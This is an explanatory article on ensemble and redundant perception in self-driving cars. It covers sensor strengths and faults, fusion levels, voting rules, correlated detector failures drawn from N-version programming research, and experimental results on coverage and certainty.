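# Ensemble perception in autonomous driving: robustness, interpretability and the evidence

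## What an ensemble perception system is and what it must withstand

An ensemble perception system is the part of a self-driving car in which several models, sensors or complete sensing channels perceive the same road scene and a rule combines their outputs into one. Each model, or each sensor together with its model, is a member of the ensemble. The rule must settle disagreements, because two detectors may output different objects and the car can act on only one picture of the road. The ensemble's behaviour therefore depends on the rule as well as on its members.

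### From sensor data to a list of objects

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) divides automated driving into sensing, perception and control. Sensing collects raw data. Perception turns the data into a description of where the car is and what surrounds it. Control plans a path from that description and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Perception usually relies on deep neural networks, which learn their task from large sets of labelled examples. Such a network can classify an object, assign a class to every pixel of an image (semantic segmentation), or locate and classify every object in view (object detection). For each object, a detector outputs an enclosing box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The planning software works from these detections, so it cannot brake for a pedestrian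 the detector missed and may brake hard for one detected by mistake.

Three kinds of sensor supply most of the data. A camera focuses light onto an image sensor, and a processor turns the signal into a picture. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025) write in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* that cameras provide the fine visual detail needed to recognise objects, traffic signs and lane markings. A camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from geometry. Darkness, glare, a low sun, fog and raindrops on the lens degrade the picture.

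Lidar emits laser light and measures how long the reflections take to return (some designs measure a shift in frequency instead). This produces a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Because lidar carries its own light source, it works at night. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that interfere with it: fog, rain and snow scatter the beam, highly absorptive surfaces reflect too little of it, mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks it, and pulses from other lidars add false points. Ageing lasers and worn scanning mechanisms shorten the range or narrow the field of view.

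Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures the range, speed and angle of objects from the echoes. Darkness and bad weather have little effect on it, but its resolution is low. Echoes that bounce off a second surface on their way back produce ghost objects, and dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

These sensors are combined because they have different strengths, but some conditions weaken two of them at once. Wei and colleagues rate cameras and lidar as poor in fog and only radar as high. They rate lidar as medium in rain, while *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates it as poor in heavy rain, fog, snow and dust. In thick fog, a car with all three sensors may therefore have to rely mostly on radar, which, as *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes, provides only coarse geometry. Glass can weaken both lidar and radar. *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation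 from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) reports that glass surfaces disrupt the reflection lidar depends on, and that wood and glass can be nearly invisible to radar. A car must therefore rely mostly on its camera to detect a glass wall.

### Forms of ensemble

The simplest ensembles vary either the model or the image. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes both kinds, built in Carla, an open-source driving simulator. In one, five detectors of different design processed the same image from a central camera. In the other, a single detector processed images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart across the front of the car. Both are N-version systems, ensembles whose builders deliberately make the members different or give them different inputs so that their errors differ.

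The two designs differ in what their members share. When five models process the same image, a smear on the lens affects all of them. When one model processes images from five cameras, it may detect a child whom a parked van hides from the central camera, but extra views of a horse-drawn cart will help little if the model never learned to recognise one.

Ensemble members have less in common when they use separate sensing channels. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) gives the example of three-dimensional reconstruction, which a car can do with a pair of cameras or with lidar, using a different algorithm for each. It also describes a traffic light that transmits its state by radio, so that the car can check its camera detector's result. Members have more in common in Monte Carlo dropout, which the paper counts as a special form of ensemble.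 Engineers run one trained network many times on the same image, with different neurons switched off at random each time. If 10 of 100 runs deviate from the rest, the engineers may put the certainty of the result at 90 per cent.

In a fourth design, a learned component called a gate sets the weight of each member separately for every scene. If the members, or experts, produce outputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, the system outputs g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃, where the weights g add up to 1. On a clear day the gate might give the camera expert 0.6 and the radar expert 0.1, and in fog it might swap these weights. Possenti and colleagues describe related methods for localisation and motion estimation that reduce the weight of degraded features or replace them. A gate is more flexible than a fixed vote, but it adds a component on which all members depend. If the gate responds wrongly to fog, it can give almost no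 weight to the expert that was right.

### Networks that merge features

Many cars with several kinds of sensor do not have an ensemble in this sense. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of sensor fusion by when the data are combined. Data-level fusion merges the raw data and then runs one network on the result. Feature-level fusion uses an encoder to extract features (numerical patterns that the network computes from its input) from each sensor's data, then merges the features and produces one output. Decision-level fusion makes a separate prediction from each sensor's data and then merges the predictions.

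Only decision-level fusion leaves separate judgements to compare, but Wei and colleagues call feature-level fusion the most widely used. BEVFusion, one of their examples, combines camera and lidar features in a shared bird's-eye map and produces a single set of detections from these redundant inputs. When a pedestrian is missing from its output, an engineer cannot look up whether the camera alone would have found the person, because the network never produces a list of camera-only detections.

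Engineers build networks that merge sensor data early because a finished list of objects discards most of what the sensors recorded. A handful of lidar points and a dim shape in the image, each too weak for a detection, may be enough together if the network merges them early. Separate members give up some of that information in exchange for outputs that engineers can compare.

Some designs use two sensors in series, so the second cannot recover objects that the first misses. Frustum PointNet, which Wei and colleagues list under data-level fusion, first detects objects in the camera image, projects each detection into space as a wedge-shaped volume, and then searches the lidar points inside it. An object that the image detector misses gets no volume, so the lidar stage never examines it.

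### How the members' detections become one list

Before members can vote on an object, the system must establish that their boxes refer to the same one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With an offset of 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.43. Nagao and Machida use a threshold of 0.5, so the first pair would count as one object and the second pair as two.

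Their procedure puts all detections into a single list, groups those that have the same class and overlap sufficiently, and applies a voting rule to each group. The affirmative rule keeps whatever any member reports. The consensus rule keeps what at least half of the members report, and the unanimous rule keeps only what all of them report. Suppose that three detectors process a street scene with a van, a cyclist and a half-hidden pedestrian, and that one detector also mistakes a shadow for a person:

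| Object | Detectors that report it | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 3 | kept | kept | kept |
| Cyclist | 2 | kept | kept | dropped |
| Half-hidden pedestrian | 1 | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Shadow (false) | 1 | kept | dropped | dropped |

With only two members, one report is already half the total, so consensus and affirmative voting give the same result. A two-member system can either accept a report from either member or require both to agree.

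Researchers disagree about which rule to prefer. *Cost Effective MLaaS Federation* (2022), a study that combines object-detection services from several cloud providers, adopts affirmative voting because stricter rules may remove correct detections. *Enhancing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving by Optimizing Anchor Generation* (2021) applies the same rule to driving. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) instead discards every object that only one detector reports, because it found that such objects are generally false alarms. Both positions are reasonable, since the pedestrian and the shadow in the table each have one vote and counting votes cannot separate them. The better rule depends on whether the members tend to miss objects or report ones that aren't there, and on how harmful each error is on the road. No rule recovers an object that every member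 misses, so it matters a lot whether members fail together.

A group that survives the vote still contains several boxes, and the planner needs one. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes the others that overlap it. When two people walk close together, it may delete the second person's box as a duplicate. *Weighted boxes fusion* (Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva, 2019) introduced the method of that name, which instead averages the boxes, weighting each by its confidence. If one model puts the left edge of a car at pixel 100 with confidence 0.9 and another puts it at pixel 110 with confidence 0.6, the fused edge lies at (0.9 × 100 + 0.6 × 110) ÷ 1.5 = 104. The fused confidence starts as the average, 0.75. If a third model has no box there, the method multiplies that average by 2/3, lowering the confidence to 0.5 to reflect the lack of agreement. Solovyev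 and colleagues recommend ensembles only where real-time inference is not required, which is a problem for a moving car because each additional model adds computing time.

The usual score for a detector, alone or in an ensemble, is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes at lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises that trade-off for one class as a number between 0 and 1, and mAP is the mean over all classes. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box, measured by IoU, reaches a set threshold, often 0.5. The COCO benchmark, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, averages the score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

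mAP penalises a missed pedestrian equally at 10 metres and at 80, which is an obvious shortcoming for driving. Nagao and Machida cite several alternative measures that account for distance, collision risk or time to collision. They also object that, for ensembles, mAP scores the members and the voting rule together, because it is computed from the final list of detections. A low mAP can therefore result from poor members or a poor voting rule. In the example above, the three detectors together found every real object, but under unanimous voting the system would lose credit for two of the three objects.

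### Sensor faults and unusual scenes

Two international standards cover different hazards that a perception system must withstand. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a lidar whose laser has lost power. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's specification or performance was insufficient. For example, a camera may work properly but feed a network that fails to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard's introduction gives a lack of robustness in the "heuristics used for fusion" as one example (ISO, 2022). The rule that combines the members of an ensemble can therefore be a source of hazard.

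The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is less clear in practice. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five categories. They assign hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental faults, including dirt on a sensor window and interference, to ISO 21448. Their fifth category, combined faults, falls between the two standards, for example when a cracked lens lets in moisture that then condenses. ISO's own overview separates the standards even less strictly, listing weather and electromagnetic interference under both of them and others.

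For an ensemble, a slightly different distinction is more useful, between sensor faults and unusual scenes. In a sensor fault, a sensor's data is wrong or missing because of damage, misalignment, contamination, interference or loss. In an unusual scene, the sensors work as designed, but the objects, weather or arrangements in front of them are rare in the training data or absent from it. Mud on a lidar window is therefore a sensor fault, whichever standard covers it. Heavy snow can cause either problem, because it can clog the window and can also make the road look unlike any in the training data, even to clean sensors. Many sensor faults affect only one member, whereas all members encounter an unusual scene together. Good performance under sensor faults is therefore weak evidence of good performance in unusual scenes.

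### What "dependable" and "interpretable" mean

Researchers use "dependable" for several related properties. Vyas and Xu (2024), in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish fail-safe systems, which respond to a fault by shutting down or moving to a safe state, from fail-operational systems, which keep working at reduced performance. They argue that highly automated cars need to be fail-operational because the person inside may not be ready to take over. Nagao and Machida define reliability as the probability that the system does not output errors, and allow for systems that withhold doubtful outputs. Withholding is risky on the road because a dropped detection may have been a real pedestrian. A workable definition that combines these requirements is that perception is dependable if it remains good enough to drive by through sensor faults and unusual scenes,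 or if the system detects that it is no longer good enough while there is still time to stop safely.

"Interpretable" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, people can understand a network's inner workings. Cheng and colleagues, for example, describe networks whose training pushes each neuron to respond to one category and one region of the image, which makes it possible to write out the network's classification as a decision tree. An ensemble of ordinary networks is interpretable only in the loose sense that people can read the pattern of its members' outputs, while the members themselves stay opaque. If the camera network detects a pedestrian at 30 metres and the lidar network detects nothing, an engineer can see where the two conflict but not why the lidar network missed the person.

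Advocates of ensemble perception claim two benefits. The first is that some components can compensate for the errors of others. Vyas and Xu argue that using different components or algorithms makes a single event less likely to disable several redundant parts. They also argue that cameras, radar and lidar together give a more robust representation of the surroundings because each has its own strengths and drawbacks. Nagao and Machida similarly describe the aim of N-version detection as diversifying the results and aggregating them to reduce errors.

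The other benefit of an ensemble is that disagreement among its members can reveal a possible error. Yatbaz and colleagues describe monitors that compare several sensors or algorithms at run time and treat an inconsistency as a sign that something is wrong. Combining the outputs can hide this disagreement. Possenti and colleagues point out that masking a degraded sensor through fusion does not by itself identify which sensor is faulty, so a system has to preserve and examine the separate outputs if people are to learn from them. Yatbaz and colleagues also state that comparison works only when enough of the judgements are correct for the wrong ones to stand out. If every member misses the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the monitor detects no inconsistency.

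## Theory: when redundant detectors fail together

An ensemble's gain depends on how often its members miss the same object. Individual miss rates do not determine how often this happens, so two ensembles of equally good detectors can gain very different amounts. Most of the theory comes from 1980s research on redundant computer programs and applies to detectors with little change.

### The gain from independent errors

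Two errors are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose that three detectors each miss 10 per cent of objects, independently, and decide by majority. The majority misses an object when exactly two detectors miss it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 per cent) or when all three do (0.1³ = 0.1 per cent), a total probability of 2.8 per cent. Five such detectors would miss 0.86 per cent, and adding more would bring the rate arbitrarily close to zero.

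If the detectors' misses are not independent, we can infer very little about the majority's miss rate from the fact that each detector misses 10 per cent of objects. The majority misses nothing if no two detectors ever miss the same object, and 10 per cent if all three always miss the same objects. If every missed object is missed by exactly two detectors, the majority misses 15 per cent, which is more than any single detector does.

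Engineers borrowed the independence calculation from hardware, where it often works. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* says that redundant hardware succeeds because failures from physical wear are independent. It warns that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software, whose failures come from design faults. In a car, the lasers in two lidars will probably wear out at different times, but an unusual scene can make several networks fail at once.

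### Objects that are hard for every member

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independently written programs need not fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers all writing programs to the same specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. In perception, θ(x) can be the share of comparable detectors that miss object x, so it measures how hard the object is to detect.

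If two detectors come at random from this population, both miss object x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all objects, the probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average miss rate and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across objects. Independence would give p² alone. Eckhardt and Lee therefore concluded that failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in use. They thought this unlikely in most applications. It is at least as unlikely on a road, where a detector meets both a bus in daylight and a child in dark clothes at dusk.

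Suppose that 90 per cent of objects are easy, with a miss probability of 0.02, and 10 per cent are hard, with a miss probability of 0.82. Each detector still misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10 per cent of objects, exactly as before. The ensemble performs much worse:

| Objects missed by | Equal difficulty | Easy and hard objects |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two detectors | 1% | 6.8% |
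| A majority of three | 2.8% | 9.25% |
| A majority of five | 0.86% | 9.6% |
| All three of three | 0.1% | 5.5% |

Voting nearly eliminates misses among the easy objects, but it raises the miss rate on the hard ones from 82 to 91 per cent, because most detectors miss them and outvote any that don't. Five detectors do worse than three for the same reason. The correlation between two detectors' errors in this example is 0.64, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always err together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured similar correlations, from 0.57 to 0.74, between pairs of small image classifiers.

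Eckhardt and Lee also worked through milder cases. In one, about 99 per cent of inputs caused no failures, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs were harder than others, it took 17 programs to reach that rate. Five programs still reduced failures about a hundredfold, compared with the more than hundred-thousandfold reduction that independence predicts.

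They also proved that if no input makes more than half of the population fail, a majority vote fails less often on average than a single program. If some inputs do make most of the population fail, adding programs cannot lower the failure rate below a certain minimum. The result concerns averages over many randomly drawn ensembles. A particular pair of detectors may miss entirely different objects, and engineers can try to find or build such a pair.

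### Members that differ by design

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to cover this deliberate kind of diversity. In place of one population of programs they assumed two, each produced by a different method, so that an input has two difficulties, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). The probability that a program from each population fails on the same input is

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

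The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. Diverse designs can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's model rules this out for random draws from a single population, because the covariance is then a variance, which cannot be negative.

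The earlier example can illustrate this. Let a camera detector and a radar detector each miss 2 per cent of the objects that are easy for it and 82 per cent of the tenth that are hard for it. How often both miss an object depends on how far the two sets of hard objects overlap:

| Share of the camera's hard objects that are also hard for the radar | Both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36% |
| One tenth | 1% |
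| Half | 3.6% |
| All | 6.8% |

The detectors match the 1 per cent result for independent detectors only if a tenth of the camera's hard objects are also hard for the radar. A second detector with a slightly higher miss rate may therefore be the better choice if different objects are hard for it.

The overlap between detectors' failures can change as engineers improve each detector. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood examined a trade-off in debugging, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) found a related effect in a neural network that classified network traffic as clean or as an attack. Retraining raised its accuracy from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it then misclassified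 784 of 170,603 test items that it had previously classified correctly. If a camera network had been correctly handling such cases where the lidar was weak, retraining could make both fail together even as every accuracy score improved. Bloomfield and colleagues did not observe this in a vehicle, but they had no evidence to rule it out.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work among themselves. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27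 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

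About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification required the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

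The experiment provoked a long dispute. Some critics objected that students had written the programs, which were 327 to 1,004 lines long, far shorter than most real-time systems. Knight and Leveson replied that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had produced several of the shared faults, and that designers would probably duplicate only small, critical parts of a large system. Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop it, argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented many of the common faults. Cai, Lyu and Vouk later compared two projects in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* and still called the correlation of faults debatable.

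Much of this dispute was about whether diversity is worth its cost, which rejecting independence does not settle. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean that N-version programming fails to work, and their published counts support a moderate case for it. A randomly chosen pair of their programs failed together about 54 times less often than a single program failed. If a three-program vote fails whenever two of its programs do, the average vote failed about 19 times less often than the average program. Had the programs failed independently, that factor would have been roughly 640. Bloomfield and colleagues, who also drew on a programming competition with thousands of entrants, put the usual gain at one or two orders of magnitude.

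*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program again because language models produce them cheaply. This makes it easier to add members to an ensemble, but Eckhardt and Lee's floor on the failure rate remains wherever most of the versions fail on the same inputs.

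### Misses against false alarms

So far the calculations have counted only misses. A voting rule also determines how many false alarms reach the planner, and with two members it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Take members that miss a real object with a probability of 5 per cent and report an object in an empty scene with a probability of 2 per cent, all independently:

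| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 5% | 2% |
| Either of two suffices | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Both of two must agree | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.73% | 0.12% |

If a detection by either member is enough, the pair misses an object only when both members miss it (0.05²), but raises a false alarm whenever at least one member does (1 − 0.98²). If both must agree, the pair raises a false alarm only when both members do, but misses an object whenever at least one member misses it. With a third member, a majority vote can reduce both errors at once, which is the main argument for preferring it to a pair.

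Correlation affects the two rules in opposite ways. If the members' misses have a correlation of 0.3, both members miss the same object 1.7 per cent of the time, so the "either" rule misses nearly seven times as many objects as it would if the misses were independent. The rule that requires agreement misses 8.3 per cent of objects, slightly fewer than under independence, because the misses coincide more often. Independent misses are therefore most important for the "either" rule, while the agreement rule needs independent false alarms.

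Majority voting also overrules a single module that is right when the others are wrong. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a car in which several perception and planning modules vote on each action. In their example, four modules correctly classify a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car correctly drives on. The car would also drive on if the object were a person and four modules classified it as a bag. Their scheme comes from distributed computing, where 3f + 1 modules can tolerate f faulty ones, so four modules can tolerate one. The guarantee fails if one unusual scene misleads two of the four. deVadoss and Artzt therefore recommend diverse models and training data, but the protocol cannot ensure that these are diverse enough.

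### Mobileye's argument for testing channels separately

Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driving systems, has built a safety argument on redundancy. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a target of at most one accident-causing sensing error per billion hours of driving. To check this directly, a company would have to record more than a billion hours, which they equate to a year's driving by 3.3 million cars, and it could have to start again if it changed the system.

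They propose three subsystems that rely on different technologies, each of which decides whether the situation is dangerous. A majority settles the matter. Their argument separates a safety-critical miss, in which the system takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, from a safety-critical ghost, in which it sees danger where there is none and may brake hard in front of a following car. It also replaces full independence with a weaker condition. Two errors are "one side c-approximate independent" if

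P(both occur) ≤ c × P(first) × P(second).

With c = 1, the errors coincide no more often than under independence. With c = 10, they may coincide ten times as often.

If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, any given pair misses together with probability at most cp². The majority can miss only if at least one of the three pairs does, so it misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the total probability of error is at most 6cp². For c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each subsystem may make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that tests on the order of 10⁵ examples for each subsystem can replace tests on the order of 10⁹ examples for the whole system.

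The argument still holds with a fair amount of dependence, because the required testing grows only with the square root of c. Averaged over all pairs, Knight and Leveson's programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence implies. If sensing channels also had a c of 36, each would have to go about 465,000 hours between errors of each kind, which is six times the original figure but still far below a billion hours.

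Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that c should be small. Irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but seldom a camera, while bad weather can mislead a camera but seldom radar. Bad weather also impairs lidar, but the camera may miss objects while the lidar reports ghosts from particles in the air. They treat misses and ghosts separately, so these errors do not count as coinciding. They add that a lidar in heavy fog will make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop does little harm.

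This last part is weaker than the case for radar. Fog also shortens the range at which lidar detects real objects, and strong light can blind a camera and a lidar together. Shared conditions raise c even if the channels are otherwise independent. Suppose that both channels are 100 times as likely to err in 1 per cent of driving hours as in the rest, perhaps because of weather, and that their errors are independent within each group of hours. Then c is about 25. If the bad conditions are rarer and worse, at 0.1 per cent of hours and 1,000 times the usual risk, c rises to about 250.

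Mobileye has since adopted a two-channel design in which one channel drives on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which builds on the company's safety model, likewise argues that engineers should assess redundancy and independence across the whole system rather than sensor by sensor. The three-channel bound does not apply to this design. If the car responds to a warning from either channel, the probability of a miss is at most cp², but the probability of a ghost can reach 2p. If p is one in 100,000 hours, misses could be extremely rare while ghosts occur as often as once in 50,000 hours. That may be acceptable because many ghosts cause only a needless slowdown, but testing the two channels separately supports a much stronger claim about misses than about false braking.

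### How hard the assumption is to verify

Testing each channel separately cannot show that c is small. If an event made all the channels miss the same danger once in a million hours, it would add only 10⁻⁶ to each channel's hourly error rate. That is well within the allowance of one error in 77,000 hours, so every channel could still pass its own test, but the complete system would miss its target by a factor of 1,000. The event would have only about a 10 per cent chance of occurring in 100,000 hours of testing.

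Gottschalk and colleagues calculated what such dependence does to the amount of test data. For two channels with equal error rates p and a correlation ρ between their errors, the probability that both err is approximately p² + ρp. When p is very small, the second term dominates unless ρ is about as small as p. They estimated how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that perception is safe enough for a car with a tenth of the fatal accidents of human drivers. Under their most favourable assumptions, the figures were:

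| System | Errors independent | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.5 trillion frames | – |
| Two channels | 52 million | 37 billion |
| Three channels | 1.5 million | 5 billion |

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost more than a trillion euros. Two independent channels would shrink the task enough for a large company to attempt it, but a correlation of 0.01 between the channels would make it about 700 times larger than if they were independent. They note that correlations this low are rare in nature.

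A company could try to measure the correlation and show that it is small enough, but this would take roughly as much data as testing the complete system directly. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, N. For a two-channel system with a permitted failure rate of p_tol, the correlation must be no larger than about √p_tol, so N must be at least a few times 1/p_tol, as in a direct test. For a target of one failure per billion hours, with each hour as one observation, this comes to between 2.7 and 13.8 billion hours, depending on the confidence required. Validating the channels separately therefore saves driving only if engineers can justify the independence assumption by other means.

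### What diversity can offer without independence

The best argument for diverse members is that they can reduce missed objects even if the ensemble cannot reach one error in a billion hours. If a report from either of two members is enough, the pair misses only the objects that both members miss. It therefore cannot miss more than its better member, however strongly their errors are correlated, though it raises more false alarms. Knight and Leveson's programs all received the same inputs and followed the same specification, yet groups of three failed far less often than single programs. A camera and a radar receive different inputs, so there is good reason to expect some of their difficult cases to differ.

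Engineers can also reduce the overlap directly. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers deliberately look for causes that could disable several components and change the design to remove them. For a car, that could mean separate power supplies, sensor windows that do not get dirty at the same time, and training data from different sources. Each change removes a known common cause, and an engineer can check it without billions of hours of driving. This approach does not remove causes that nobody has thought of, and a list of known causes cannot show how many others remain.

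Only measurements can establish how difficult real road scenes are for each detector, how much the detectors' difficult cases overlap, and how often a car will meet such cases. Theory cannot supply these values because they depend on the particular detectors and roads. Large overlaps are much easier to measure than tiny ones are to rule out. With 10,000 independent labelled objects, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.01. That is precise enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from one near zero, but not nearly precise enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

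## Experiments with several detectors on camera images

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that members fail together when the same objects are hard for all of them. Running several detectors on the same labelled images is the simplest way to measure how often this happens. Nagao and Machida tested their five-model and five-camera systems on 2,000 frames per camera from a simulated town, where the simulator supplied the true box around every object. The five models were YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD, and the five-camera system used only YOLOv8n.

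### Coverage and certainty

*On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) defines two measures of an ensemble that do not depend on a voting rule. Coverage is the share of images that at least one member classifies correctly, and certainty is the share that all members classify correctly. These definitions are too coarse for street scenes, because a single missed object would make the whole image count as an error.

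Nagao and Machida therefore count objects. For each image they list every real object and every false detection by any member. A member errs on an item if it misses a real object or reports a false one. Averaged over all images,

coverage = 1 − the share of items on which every member errs,

certainty = 1 − the share of items on which at least one member errs.

In their example, an image shows a person, a bike and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Under the older definitions both measures would be zero, because neither detector got the whole image right.

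Under this definition, coverage can rise when a detector gets worse. Suppose that one of the two detectors also reports three objects that aren't there. The list now has six items, and the other detector is right about the three false ones because it doesn't report them. The dog is still the only item that both detectors get wrong, so coverage rises to 5/6, while certainty falls to 1/6. High coverage therefore means that the members share few errors, although each may still make many.

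Nagao and Machida argue that the reliability of an ensemble lies between its certainty and its coverage under any voting rule, because no rule can recover what every member gets wrong or discard what every member gets right. The earlier example of a van, a cyclist, a half-hidden pedestrian and a shadow agrees with this. Its three detectors have a coverage of 1 and a certainty of 1/4. Affirmative and consensus voting each get three of the four items right, and unanimous voting gets two. No rule reaches the upper limit, because it would have to accept the single report of a pedestrian and reject the single report of a shadow.

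The upper limit does not hold for rules that average boxes, which Nagao and Machida did not test. Suppose a car extends horizontally from pixel 100 to pixel 200. One model places the car's left and right edges at 50 and 255, and another places them at 135 and 250. Both get the top and bottom edges right. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.49 and 0.43, so both count as misses at the usual threshold of 0.5. The two boxes overlap enough for the system to group them, and their average, which runs from 92.5 to 252.5, has an IoU of 0.63. The averaged box therefore counts as correct, although both models missed the car.

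The mAP scores in the study cannot be used to test the claim either, because mAP is on a different scale. YOLOv8n alone, for example, has a coverage and certainty of 0.806 but an mAP of 0.522, which is outside the supposed range. A direct test would measure the share of listed items that the combined output gets right.

### Five models or five cameras

The results for the two kinds of ensemble were:

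| Members | Models: coverage | Models: certainty | Models: consensus mAP | Cameras: coverage | Cameras: certainty | Cameras: consensus mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.559 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.374 |

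Adding a model to the ensemble can never lower coverage or raise certainty, so only the size of the changes is informative. The share of items on which every model errs fell from 19.4 per cent with one model to 4.4 per cent with five. Adding the second model produced almost two thirds of that reduction.

The voted output improved much less. The best single model, RetinaNet, had an mAP of 0.588. Four models together scored only 0.021 above that, and five scored 0.029 below it. The fifth model, SSD, was the weakest, with an mAP of 0.427. Adding it also made the consensus rule stricter, from two votes out of four to three out of five. For two to five members, the required share of votes is 50, 67, 50 and 60 per cent, and the score moves in the opposite direction each time the share changes. Part of the peak at four models may therefore come from a lenient threshold.

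Nagao and Machida then added YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n and tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples of the seven detectors. Three pairs and one triple, all including RetinaNet, scored higher than RetinaNet alone, but by no more than 0.005. The study gives no margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance in 2,000 frames from one simulated town. An engineer who knew that RetinaNet was the best detector would lose little by running it alone. Machida argues more convincingly for redundancy in a new environment, where nobody yet knows which model will do best.

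Affirmative voting scored highest in 31 of the 35 triples and unanimous voting in none. Nagao and Machida nevertheless recommend unanimous voting for ensembles with high certainty, because certainty correlated with mAP under that rule (r = 0.47). The correlation shows that such ensembles tend to do better under unanimous voting than other ensembles do, but not that unanimous voting is the best rule for them.

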